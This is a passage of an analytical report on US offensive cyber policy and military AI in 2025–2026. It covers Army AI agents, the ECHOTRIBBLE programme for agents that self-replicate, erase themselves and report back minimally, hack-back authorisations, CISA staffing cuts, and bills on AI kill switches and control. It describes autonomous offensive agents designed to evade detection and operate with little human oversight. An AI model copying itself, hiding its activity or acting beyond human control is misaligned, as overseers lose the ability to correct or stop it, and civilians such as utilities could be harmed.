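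The cause of the delay also matters. The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months in models has little military value because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official who now works for the security company Binary Defense, told the publication that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is the gap "between prototype and trusted operational use". Closing that gap requires clean data, clear authority to act and records of what the system did. If Estes is right, cutting tests would save time at the wrong stage, since operators would still have to learn whether they could trust the product.

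The Cipher Brief also complains that Washington calls AI urgent while trimming the agencies and budgets that would use it. That is only partly true of the Pentagon, which has requested another $4.2 billion for its own AI infrastructure in 2027, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*. But all of that money depends on Congress passing another special spending law like the one it passed in July 2025.

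### Any model, including a Chinese one

In November 2025 Brigadier General Reid Novotny became Cyber Command's first chief AI officer. He wants operators to be able to switch models whenever a better one appears, whoever made it. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), he says the infrastructure has to be ready "just in case our operators want an open-source made-in-China model".

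The command had a practical reason for not depending on one supplier. Anthropic had refused to lift its restrictions on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously used only for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. At the time of Novotny's interview, the NSA already had access to Claude Mythos Preview, but the White House was still negotiating over access for other agencies.

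Novotny did not say why an American military hacker might prefer a Chinese model. One plausible reason is that an open-weight model can run on an isolated network. Congress has banned the Pentagon from using DeepSeek, which limits operators' choice, but other Chinese models remain. His plan assumes that each side can use the other's models, which fits poorly with the idea that the country with the best models wins.

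He ruled out full autonomy, saying the command "would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool". On the risk that a model might attack a hospital or school, he said existing laws and rules of war already cover it and the command tests whether a model follows them. He also said the purpose of the military is to be "less secure and a little bit more dangerous".

Lori Reynolds, a retired general who led the Marine Corps' cyber force, told a conference that persistent engagement is now "insufficient by itself". The military designed it for a small number of sophisticated adversaries, and AI is likely to strain it. She still thinks the United States should fight hackers as far from its own territory as possible.

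### Task Force Lexington

Army Cyber Command, the Army's part of the force, set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build AI agents that do the jobs of its staff. The task force began with about a dozen people under a colonel. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that the first agents took on a few roles, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst (a person who looks for ways into a target's network). By October the task force had designed agents for every role in a Cyber Protection Team, the kind of unit that hunts for intruders on military networks.

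The agents train in a closed test environment before they work on the Army's part of the Pentagon network. Human staff check their work every day and retrain them when needed. A board then decides whether an agent may do a given task without supervision, according to Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said in October that a human was still in the loop for all work. He said that so far none of the agents had strayed, and that the command intends to loosen its guardrails gradually as they prove themselves.

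Eubank said an agent finished in two days what takes an analytic support officer six months. If the work was as good, that matters far more than a few months' lead in models, but he did not describe the task or how the Army checked the result. An agent could plausibly read six months of reports in two days, but a person may need much longer to check its conclusions.

Most of the agents the Army has described are defensive, but Eubank told the same conference that the command was using agents to secure, defend "or attack" networks (MeriTalk, 2026). Brandon Pugh, the Army's chief adviser on cyber policy, who was on the panel with him, warned against holding back because of "potential fears", arguing that "bad actors" would use the technology whatever rules Washington adopted. This resembles the argument that the US is in a race with China, but it applies equally to criminals and does not depend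 on anyone winning.

The Army is also buying a purely defensive system, Project Griffin, which is supposed to detect intruders and act against them within limits that a human operator sets. More than 100 companies applied, and in October the Army chose two for the first awards.

### ECHOTRIBBLE

The most aggressive project to become public is ECHOTRIBBLE, which Sam Biddle revealed in The Intercept on 19 October 2026 after obtaining documents the Army had given to possible contractors. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) explains that the Army wants agents that can enter an adversary's network, find a target and disable or delete it, then erase themselves. The agents should also copy themselves to other devices on the way. A document answering contractors' questions describes the programme as mainly offensive.

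The Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, a non-profit in Georgia that connects the Army with technology companies, says on the project's web page that the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight". People would still set triggers in advance that determine what the agent attacks and where, but after that it is supposed to report back as little as possible.

This requirement follows from the kind of operation the Army has in mind. Every message between an agent and its operators gives the victim another chance to detect the agent, and an agent on a network with no outside connection may be unable to send any. An operator who wants both stealth and access to isolated networks therefore has to give up some control. That would be true without a Chinese competitor, but officials could be more willing to accept the loss of control if they believe China will field such agents first.

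The Army presented the project to companies on 24 June and published a formal notice on 16 July. It received 65 proposals, picked five and assessed them between 6 and 8 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*. KultureGeek's *ECHOTRIBBLE* adds that the Army chose one candidate on 8 October for a future contract, but other accounts do not confirm this. There is no sign yet of a working tool.

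Experts who spoke to The Intercept had several objections. Hyrum Anderson, who co-founded the AI security company Abundant, worried that if an adversary ran its hacking operation through the computers of an American water utility, the agent could shut the utility down while following the trail. William Marcellino, who studies military AI at RAND, said that commanders trust a 19-year-old Marine with a loaded weapon because he knows enough about the world to recognise when he shouldn't fire, and that current public AI systems lack this knowledge. GeekWeek's *USA chce AI do cyberataków na wrogów* reports that David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, called it extremely dangerous to build autonomous systems for neutralising threats when developers have such limited control over how AI behaves.

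Anderson's objection seems the hardest to answer. Human hackers also pass through civilian computers, but if they find themselves in a water company's network they can stop and ask a lawyer, which an agent designed to stay silent can't do. The Army could reduce this danger by limiting where the agent may copy itself, or by making it stop when it doesn't recognise a network. Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions about what safeguards it planned.

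The project is also hard to reconcile with the generals' public statements. Novotny had promised never to release a tool without a human in the loop, and Eubank said the same about current work a week before the documents appeared. An operator who sets a trigger and hears nothing until the agent has finished is in the loop only at the beginning. Strictly, nobody has broken a promise, because "minimal" oversight is still some oversight and ECHOTRIBBLE is not in use.

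### What the "AI Force" is

On 19 September 2026 Trump announced on social media that he was forming an "AI Force" and would soon name an AI "czar". He compared it to the Space Force, the military branch he set up in his first term. The post had little to do with hacking. Trump wrote that the government would help AI and watch over it as it grew, and dismissed fears about the technology as a hoax. He wrote that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else and he meant to "keep it that way", according to Townhall's *Trump Announces the Launch of an 'AI Force'* (2026).

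In September 2026 the AI Force was a name and a statement of support for the industry. The announcement did not include a structure, a budget, a leader or a starting date, as The Indian Express' *Trump wants an ‘AI force’. What does that actually mean?* (2026) pointed out the next day. Trump did not say whether the new body would be military or civilian. On 22 September, Graham's *Trump wants an ‘AI Force.’ What would that actually look like?* (2026) still found few details about its mission or authority. Congress created the Space Force by law, and an AI Force with the same standing would also need a law.

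### Twenty and the private market

Former military hackers and security professionals founded Twenty in 2024. The company uses AI to automate breaking into networks, including some tasks that it says can take people weeks. Joseph Lin, its chief executive, says that he and his colleagues started it "to industrialize cyber warfare". Twenty advertises what it does, whereas other companies that sell hacking tools to the American government have traditionally avoided attention.

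In the summer of 2025 Twenty signed contracts worth up to $12.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Military Hackers Go on Offense With Help From Cyber Startup* (2025). In June 2026 it raised $100 million from investors led by the venture capital firm Accel, at a valuation of $1 billion. The Next Web's *A startup that builds offensive cyber weapons just became a $1bn unicorn* notes that an earlier round of $38 million included In-Q-Tel, an investment fund with ties to the CIA. The valuation is about 80 times the maximum value of the 2025 contracts. Twenty may also have secret contracts, but its investors are evidently betting that the government will buy much more hacking than it has so far.

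Lin argues that deterrence in cyberspace works only if adversaries face "credible consequences". His examples are Chinese pre-positioning in American infrastructure and Russian activity around the war in Ukraine. He told The Next Web that an administration was calling for offensive cyber operations to be a national priority "for the first time". His argument for deterrence rests on real intrusions and does not depend on which country has the better models. But the intrusions don't show that striking back would stop them, and Lin has an obvious interest in the government trying. Volt Typhoon has rebuilt its relay network at least once after American officials broke it up, which suggests modest consequences do not deter it.

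Twenty has not disclosed which AI models it uses. SiliconANGLE's *AI cyber warfare startup Twenty raises $100M at $1B valuation* (2026) infers from Twenty's funding that the company probably isn't building a frontier model, since the hardware for one costs billions of dollars. Twenty most likely adapts models from larger companies, as Cyber Command does.

### The sums compared

| Item | Amount | Period |
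|---|---|---|
| Cyber Command's AI research request | $138 million | 2027 |
| Money Twenty has raised | $138 million | 2024 to June 2026 |
| Cyber Command's AI money in the 2025 law | $250 million | To September 2029 |
| Offensive cyber operations in the 2025 law | $1 billion | Four years |
| Pentagon AI infrastructure request | $4.2 billion | 2027 |
| Pentagon cyberspace operations request | $7.7 billion | 2027 |
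| Pentagon request mainly for protecting networks and weapons | $12.1 billion | 2027 |

These amounts cover different periods, and some are requests that Congress may change. The intelligence agencies also have secret budgets, so the public figures for hacking are a minimum.

The Pentagon still plans to spend more on protecting its own systems than on cyber operations of all kinds. That spending does little for hospitals, telephone companies or water utilities, which depend on their own budgets and on civilian agencies such as CISA. TechRadar noted that the $1 billion for offence followed significant cuts to government cybersecurity. After the breaches that officials suspect Chinese hackers carried out with ARTEX, Bennie Thompson, the leading Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, called for rebuilding CISA, Gulf News reported.

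Commercial spending is far larger. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, a rate at which it would spend the $138 million Cyber Command requested for AI in 15 hours. The government is therefore paying to adapt and connect models whose abilities come almost entirely from private investment. Cancelling the whole request would barely slow the progress of American models at hacking, but it would delay the military's use of them.

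### Would the money exist without the race?

The $1 billion for offensive operations, the $250 million for Cyber Command's AI and the $138 million request add up to about $1.4 billion. Only the $138 million, a tenth of the total, has its own published justification that names China. Congress assigned the $1 billion, 72 percent of the total, to Indo-Pacific Command, which implies China without naming it, and gave no reason for the $250 million. The Pentagon did cite China's "unprecedented military buildup" in support of its entire $113.3 billion request under the 2025 law. But that request also covered barracks repairs and help with childcare fees, so the citation is very weak evidence of why anyone wanted AI for hackers.

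Cyber Command made two different arguments in its justification. It warned that China and others were "investing heavily in AI, cloud computing, and advanced analytics" to gain an advantage, which is a claim about a race. It also warned that they wanted to hold American infrastructure at risk, which describes pre-positioning and would be alarming however capable AI was.

The programme seems to have begun before Chinese hacking or Chinese AI progress was prominent in the news. In the defence law for fiscal year 2023, passed in December 2022, Congress ordered Cyber Command to write a five-year AI plan. That was five months before Microsoft exposed Volt Typhoon and two years before DeepSeek released R1. The command set up an AI task force in 2024, also before R1. Substantial funding came only in 2025, when lawmakers had both Chinese hacking and Chinese AI in mind. The opening statement at a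 US Senate hearing on Cyber Command that year mentioned newly detected Chinese hacking groups and included the claim that, after R1, "competitive advantage will now be measured in weeks and months, not years". The suspected ARTEX breaches became public too late to explain any of these budgets.

Chinese intrusions alone would not have justified offensive agents. Volt Typhoon got in through poorly protected devices and stolen passwords, and the direct response to that is better protection. To justify American break-ins in response, officials also have to believe that disrupting hackers at their source works. Cyber Command has believed this since 2018, and the March 2026 cyber strategy gave the command more freedom to act on it. Because it also has to deal with Russian, North Korean and criminal hackers, the command would want to run more operations than its staff can handle. Software that does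 six months of work in two days would be attractive even if China had no competitive models. Intrusions and doctrine together can probably explain the $1 billion and much of the growth in the operations budget.

They explain the hurry less well. A plan from 2022 could have kept growing slowly, but funding jumped after Chinese models had nearly caught up. The race framing probably made the AI budgets larger and earlier, and it made Hegseth's case for accepting imperfect systems more persuasive. Its influence is clearest in the AI Force, which Trump justified by citing the American lead over China.

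## The turn to offence in US cybersecurity policy

Before 2018 the American military needed slow, case-by-case White House approval for most attacks on foreign computers, and it mainly dealt with hackers once they had reached an American network. The strategy of persistent engagement ended much of that waiting. Cyber Command watches the servers, accounts and malicious software that foreign hackers are preparing, and tries to disable them before an operation starts. It also sends teams to allied countries, at their invitation, to look for the same hackers. In theory, hackers who have to keep rebuilding have less time to attack, and this effect accumulates.

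The best-known success came on the day of the 2018 congressional elections, when Cyber Command reportedly cut off the internet connection of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that posted propaganda under false American names. In 2020 it disrupted Trickbot, a network of hijacked computers that ransomware gangs used, though the gangs had much of it working again within weeks. Matthew Ferren's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat* also credits the doctrine with dismantling the Islamic State's online propaganda, but the main operation against it began in 2016. A short interruption can matter a lot on election day or against a gang with limited staff, but it matters less against an intelligence service that has been in a network for five years and can wait out the disruption.

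### The strategy of March 2026

On 6 March 2026 the White House released *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), a seven-page document built on six "pillars". It does not name China or Russia, and it mentions Iran and the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro only as targets of past American operations. But its references to "low cost" AI with built-in censorship, and to "adversary vendors" that American utilities should stop buying from, appear to refer to China. The word "race" came from the headline of Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026).

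The first pillar, on shaping adversaries' behaviour, is the offensive one. The White House promised to use every kind of defensive and offensive operation and to defeat adversaries "before they breach our networks and systems", which is the same approach as persistent engagement. It also said it would not confine its responses to cyberspace, so it might answer a hacking campaign with sanctions or more severe measures. Finally, it promised to "unleash the private sector" with incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks.

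The second pillar covers regulation. The White House wrote that cyber defence should not be "a costly checklist that delays preparedness, action, and response". This criticism has some merit, since a company may have to report the same intrusion to several regulators on different forms. But the strategy allows for both merging duplicate rules and having fewer rules, which are different policies.

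The third and fourth pillars cover defence. For federal networks, the White House wants encryption that future quantum computers cannot break, systems that check every request, even from users already inside the network, and more searches for intruders. For critical infrastructure, it promises to harden power, banking, telephone networks, data centres, water and hospitals, keep adversaries out and restore service quickly if they get in. The infrastructure pillar is the most relevant to Volt Typhoon's intrusions, but it sets no minimum standard, deadline or budget. EDUCAUSE's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* notes that the administration had no detailed plan for how CISA would do its part with its remaining capacity.

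The strategy covers AI under its fifth pillar, on keeping American superiority in new technologies. The government is to protect data centres and models, use AI tools to "detect, divert, and deceive" intruders, and adopt AI agents to expand both "network defense and disruption". The word "disruption" makes AI agents that hack part of national strategy, in a sentence otherwise about protecting networks. The sixth pillar covers training and recruitment and calls the cyber workforce a strategic asset.

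The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that each of the strategy's six pillars mirrors earlier government policy. The first resembles the "layered cyber deterrence" that a congressional commission proposed years earlier. An action plan might have distinguished the strategy from earlier policy. The national cyber director, who advises the president on cybersecurity, had promised one but did not release it with the strategy.

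### Companies that hack for the government

The month the strategy came out, officials denied that unleashing companies meant letting them attack anyone. "We're not interested in fighting pirates with pirates," said Thomas Lind, an adviser in the national cyber director's office, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House authorizes private companies to launch 'hack-back' cyberattacks*. Five months later, on 12 August, Trump signed a memorandum that lets selected companies do roughly what Lind had rejected.

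The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) allows vetted companies to propose operations against foreign criminal groups. A company may break in secretly to gather intelligence, or disrupt and destroy systems and data. Officials from the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security must both review each operation and approve it in writing, and they can require the company to put up at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks its contract. A company that hits an American system by mistake must stop and report it. The two departments' programme directors cannot approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure someone, but Tom's Hardware notes that the memorandum does not prohibit such operations outright and leaves authority over them to a classified annex.

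The programme excludes state hackers, so no company could use it against Volt Typhoon. The boundary is less clear for China's contractors. A group is excluded only if it is part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under a government's direction, and officials are to assume that it is neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A firm like i-Soon, which sometimes stole data first and looked for a government buyer afterwards, might therefore count as a criminal group. Beijing could well regard an attack on such a firm as an attack on its own intelligence service.

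Joshua Steinman, who worked on cyber policy in Trump's first White House, expects many companies to see the programme as a way into government work, according to WUWM's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026). Arthur Tellis, a former Pentagon official, thinks the companies would be better at surveillance than at disrupting criminals. A former senior intelligence official says in *Trump gives green light to US companies to aim hacks at cybercriminals* that approved companies might be able to do things the government's own agencies are not allowed to do. Jake Williams of the security company Hunter Strategy warned that employees who take part could count as combatants without uniforms when they travel abroad. The White House left many of these questions to operating procedures due within 60 days, and CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational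 Cybercrime* concludes that the missing details will determine whether the effort succeeds.

### What happened to defence

While the government was preparing to attack more, it was dismissing many of the people who defend civilian networks.

| Date | CISA employees |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3,300 |
| May 2025 | 2,540 |
| January 2026 | 2,389 |

CISA lost 28 percent of its staff in a year, based on figures in MeriTalk's *CISA Loses Workers as DHS Shutdown Drags On, Acting Director Says*. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that those who left included members of the agency's red teams, who attack government systems to find weaknesses before intruders do. Early in 2026, a funding dispute over immigration shut down CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, and only about 40 percent of CISA's staff kept working. Six technical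 specialists from teams such as threat hunting resigned in one day during the shutdown.

The administration had asked for even deeper cuts. Its 2026 budget would have abolished 1,083 positions. For 2027 it proposed abolishing another 867 and cutting $386 million, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Budget Request Targets Partnerships, Cuts Nearly 900 Jobs*. ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’* puts the cut at about $700 million. Even the smaller sum is more than the average of $250 million a year that Congress added in 2025 for offensive operations. The division that works with companies and foreign partners would have lost 120 of its 145 positions.

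The White House accused CISA of having been a hub of censorship. Temple-Raston and Smalley (2025), in *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA*, traced the cuts to anger at what the White House saw as the agency's part in suppressing conservative opinions. In 2020 Trump had fired CISA's first director for rejecting his claim that the presidential election was stolen. No one has shown that officials cut the agency to pay for hacking.

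The government also loosened security requirements on infrastructure. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Federal Communications Commission responded to Salt Typhoon by ruling that telephone companies had a legal duty to secure their networks. The commission withdrew the ruling that November by two votes to one. Its Republican majority argued that the ruling was unlawful and that the companies had already agreed to improve their security. A year later Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, suspended a requirement that defence contractors pass outside security assessments. The requirement was due to take effect on 10 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director*.

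Minimum cybersecurity standards were already facing opposition before Trump returned to office. In 2023 the Biden administration dropped an attempt to add cybersecurity to water system inspections after several states and water associations sued. The Trump administration has set some requirements for the government itself. Since June 2026, CISA has required federal agencies to fix certain especially dangerous flaws within three days.

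The administration had begun to change course on staffing by June 2026, when the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said that CISA probably needed about 600 more employees and that hiring them could take a year. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reports that about 250 prospective hires were waiting for security clearance by September. Pressure on the White House grew in November, when a week of outages hit Microsoft, Chase Bank, air traffic control and the NSA. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said no information linked the failures to each other or to an attacker, according to Los Angeles Times' *White House taps Kirsten Davies as cyber chief after outages rattle Americans* (2026). Trump still replaced the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, with Kirsten Davies. On 25 November the White House announced that CISA had hired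 more than 200 people for critical jobs, expected to hire over 400 more and was no longer subject to hiring limits, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. As of a hearing on 19 November, the agency still had nearly 1,000 fewer people than in January 2025.

### Ferren's case against relying on offence

Ferren helped write the Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy, so he is defending an approach he helped shape. He accepts that offence is useful against ransomware gangs, around elections and for gathering intelligence, but argues that it could not stop China even if American hackers were the best in the world.

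A cyber operation needs access to a particular system, and access to Chinese systems is hard to get. The Great Firewall filters traffic across the border, Chinese law requires network operators to maintain security controls, and Chinese suppliers have replaced many foreign ones. An exploit that works on one network may be useless on the next, so Cyber Command can't increase its attacks just by ordering more. China has accused the NSA of targeting its national time service for more than two years. If true, this suggests that American hackers can get into a well-guarded Chinese network, but that doing so a hundred times would take enormous resources.

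But much of what Cyber Command and the FBI would want to disrupt is outside China. Volt Typhoon works through hijacked routers and rented servers in other countries, and American investigators can reach many of these machines with a court order. For these targets, Ferren relies on his second point, that China recovers faster than the United States can disrupt it. If one contractor's infrastructure goes down, the work moves to one of dozens of others.

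Ferren's third point is that retaliation confined to computer networks will not persuade Beijing to give up stealing technology, which it regards as a route to self-sufficiency, or seeking access to American infrastructure, which it regards as preparation for war. Penalties severe enough to change its behaviour, such as sanctions or loss of access to the American market, would also hurt Americans, and Ferren sees little evidence that Washington would go through with them. He adds that Cyber Command already struggles to train enough people, and that those who spend peacetime taking down servers are not preparing to support ships and aircraft in a war over Taiwan. Supporters of offence seldom mention this problem.

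He would put the money and effort into defence, starting with minimum security requirements for all critical infrastructure. If Chinese commanders doubted that their hidden access could paralyse American forces, they would have less reason to think they could seize Taiwan before anyone responded.

### The case for more offence

The administration answers the third point by saying that previous governments never punished China. In the strategy, the White House promised to "create real risk" for adversaries and to act outside cyberspace too, which is what Ferren says deterrence would need. Its conduct has been less consistent. Trump played down the suspected ARTEX breaches by remarking that each country spies on the other, which makes a threat of serious consequences hard to believe.

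Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett, the scholars who did most to develop persistent engagement, make a better argument in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022). They contend that threats of retaliation suit nuclear weapons, which a state hopes never to see used, but not hacking, which happens every day, and that security against hacking comes from keeping the initiative. On this view, the United States can protect itself without changing Beijing's mind, as long as it makes Chinese hackers spend their time on repairs and learns enough from contact with them to close the holes they use. They agree with Ferren that deterrence is a poor fit for everyday hacking, but disagree with him over whether the effects of disruption accumulate.

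The administration also cites results. Tulsa Today's *National Cyber Director Selected* (2026) repeats its list, which includes the seizure of Chinese hacking platforms and charges against 12 Chinese contract hackers and law enforcement officers. These are government actions, and they don't show whether Chinese hackers broke into fewer networks afterwards.

Supporters hope that AI and private companies will provide the scale that Cyber Command lacks. Ferren replies that AI also helps defenders and that China is investing in it too. That help could make both Chinese and American networks harder to enter. Which side gains more probably depends on who installs patches faster, and in the US that depends partly on agencies that Washington has been shrinking.

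### What evidence would settle it

Some rough arithmetic shows what disruption would have to achieve. If the United States breaks a group's infrastructure n times a year and the group needs r weeks to recover each time, the group is out of action for a share of the year equal to

n × r / 52.

If a group needs four weeks to recover from a takedown, one takedown a year removes about 8 percent of its operating time, and halving its activity would take six or seven a year. If it needs six months, one a year would be enough. Ferren and the defenders of persistent engagement disagree largely about how long recovery takes and whether repeated takedowns lengthen or shorten it. A group that often loses its tools may run out of money and talent, or it may learn to keep a spare network ready, as Volt Typhoon seems to have done before the FBI's operation in December 2023.

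The Justice Department's seizure of the domains behind QScan and QTRouter in August 2026 is a fair test of Ferren's second point, although it was a police measure and not a military attack. The point would look right for contractors, as well as for Volt Typhoon, if the hackers who rented those products were back at work within weeks, and too pessimistic if some of them were still struggling a year later. Companies such as Lumen, which see a large part of the world's internet traffic, could measure this better than anyone else outside government, but they would have to consider whether the hackers had only become harder to detect.

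Showing deterrence requires different evidence, because a group that stops attacking may be unable to attack rather than afraid to. The evidence would have to show that Chinese hackers left American utilities alone after a specific threat while they could still get in, and no public case does. It would be stronger if the hackers returned when the threat lapsed.

Ferren's case for minimum security requirements also needs testing. Large American power companies have worked under mandatory security standards for well over a decade, while water utilities have almost none. If intruders get into both about equally often and stay about as long, such requirements are less effective than he thinks. The known methods of Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon support his case, because basic upkeep would have stopped a good deal of what they did. Upkeep would also stop criminals, whereas disrupting a Chinese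 group doesn't protect against Russian ones. The case for defence therefore seems stronger on present evidence, though this doesn't show that disruption is worthless. Upkeep also has limits, as Volt Typhoon's recent use of zero-days shows.

### Who tests a model that can hack

The Trump administration mainly sought to remove rules for AI until April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview changed its approach. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting about the model's hacking ability, according to Associated Press' *Trump Calls off Plans to Sign Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*. Officials then drafted an order under which developers could give the government access to a powerful model up to 90 days before anyone else. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports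 that some people in the industry wanted 14 days.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). He signed a revised version on 2 June.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the NSA decides which models score high enough to become "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Both steps are voluntary, and the order forbids using this process to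 require a licence or permission for a release.

The NSA is in an awkward position because it knows more than any other agency about what makes a hacking tool dangerous, but also breaks into foreign networks as part of its job. The order leaves the terms of use to be worked out with developers and does not say whether the agency could try a new model on its own targets during the 30 days. Outsiders can't easily check, because the administration completed the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

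David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, called the cut in the review period from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because companies could fit the shorter review into their other preparations without delaying a release. "In the AI race, every day counts," he wrote, as quoted in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). The longer review could have added at most 60 days, roughly a third to a half of a four-to-seven-month lead in hacking.

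The comparison is misleading, though, because the review would have delayed a model's release, not work on the next one. The developer's engineers could have kept using the model during the review. Chinese laboratories could not have trained on its outputs until it was released, so the review would have partly delayed them too. If the purpose of a lead is to give defenders time to repair flaws, an extra 60 days in which only the developer, the government and the government's chosen partners had the model might have served that purpose well. The review would mainly have hurt the companies' sales and defenders outside the chosen group, who would have had to wait for a better tool.

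In September Trump again played down the need for checks on AI and said he did not want to give up the lead over China, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Later that month he and the heads of the main American AI companies signed an accord that includes internal and external safety audits. It too is voluntary, though Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that it left open the possibility of regulation.

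### The bills before Congress

Several bills pending in December 2026 would turn parts of this voluntary system into law. Kyler (2026), in *Legislation to control AI is promising, but we need the whole world*, summarises the main features of some of them:

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan (Democrat), Jay Obernolte (Republican) | Require transparency reports and reports of serious incidents; let the government halt the release of higher-risk models |
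| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require developers to build in a way to shut models down; let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Mike Lawler (Republican) | Have a federal standards institute write rules for tracking and controlling AI agents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator sets safeguards |

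The FRONTIER Act would also require independent audits of the largest developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The race argument is stronger against some of these bills than others. Filing an incident report takes a company a few days and doesn't help China. A pause by American laboratories alone would let Chinese ones catch up, unless they relied heavily on copying American models. Sanders and Casar therefore have to argue either that the lead matters less than the danger or that China would pause too. A shutdown order falls somewhere in between, because its effect on the American lead depends on how often a government would use it. None of the four could switch off a Chinese model that hackers had already downloaded.

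All of these bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. The next Congress should be friendlier to them. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that more than half of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so any rule that Trump thinks would make America lose its lead would need a good number of Republican votes.

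### How much of this the race argument explains

The cybersecurity strategy doesn't name China, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that rivalry with China didn't shape it. Trump was seeking better relations with Xi Jinping, whom he met in May, and the National Security Strategy, published three months before the cybersecurity strategy, was just as mild about China. The administration may have had China in mind and left the name out for diplomatic reasons. The cybersecurity strategy discusses competition only in its pages on AI, where the subject is market share and technological superiority more than hacking.

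The timing doesn't suggest a response to Chinese AI either. The strategy appeared more than a year after DeepSeek's R1 and three months before GLM-5.2, while reports of Chinese intrusions had been steady since 2023. A doctrine from 2018, years of intrusions and a president who likes to retaliate are enough to explain the first pillar. The programme for companies targets criminals, whom the government would pursue even if China had no AI industry.

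The idea of a race explains even less about defence. Someone who believed that a technologically advanced rival was about to overwhelm American networks would be unlikely to start by dismissing the people who guard them, and officials gave a quite different reason for the dismissals. In the telephone ruling, the commission chose fewer rules even though the Salt Typhoon hacks, which were recent, Chinese and severe, were a strong argument for regulation. Its dislike of regulation outweighed that argument.

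Vetting is the exception, because the race's influence on it is unusually easy to see. An American model caused the alarm that led to the order, and Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, likewise dates the change in Washington's attitude to the announcement of Mythos. The race helped to weaken the policy but did not create it. Trump gave the lead over China as his reason on the day he refused to sign, which is better evidence than a later explanation, and the text then changed in the direction he wanted. Industry lobbying and his general hostility to regulation also helped to weaken the order, and Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the result as a compromise between factions inside the administration.

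The visible effect was still small. The order came 12 days late, and a voluntary review lost up to 60 days. The larger effect may be on what officials never drafted. The review was already voluntary by May, and nobody outside the White House knows whether officials would have made it compulsory under a president who did not believe that whoever wins AI wins.

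## Software flaws: keeping them, disclosing them and repairing them in time

An agency that tests AI models for hacking ability may well see one find an unrepaired software flaw, and must then decide whether to keep the flaw secret or tell the software's maker. Intelligence agencies faced this choice long before AI. American and Chinese offices run much of the same software, including Windows, Linux and the main web browsers. If the NSA keeps a flaw in one of these secret, it can use the flaw to break into Chinese networks, but American hospitals and banks stay exposed to anyone else who finds it. If the NSA tells the maker, the repair protects both countries, including the Chinese networks the NSA could have broken into.

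The United States may lose less than it seems to by disclosing a flaw, because the repair also stops Chinese hackers who already know about the flaw from using it. Keeping a flaw secret is easiest to justify when few Americans use the software, or when nobody else has the skill or computing power to exploit it, a situation NSA officials have called "nobody but us".

### How the United States decides

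The US government makes the choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" are the competing interests of different agencies. It published the rules in November 2017 after critics complained that officials were exploiting flaws instead of reporting them, as Inside Privacy's *White House releases vulnerability equities policy and processes* explains. Earlier that year, hackers had used exploits stolen from the NSA in attacks around the world. The process has five steps:

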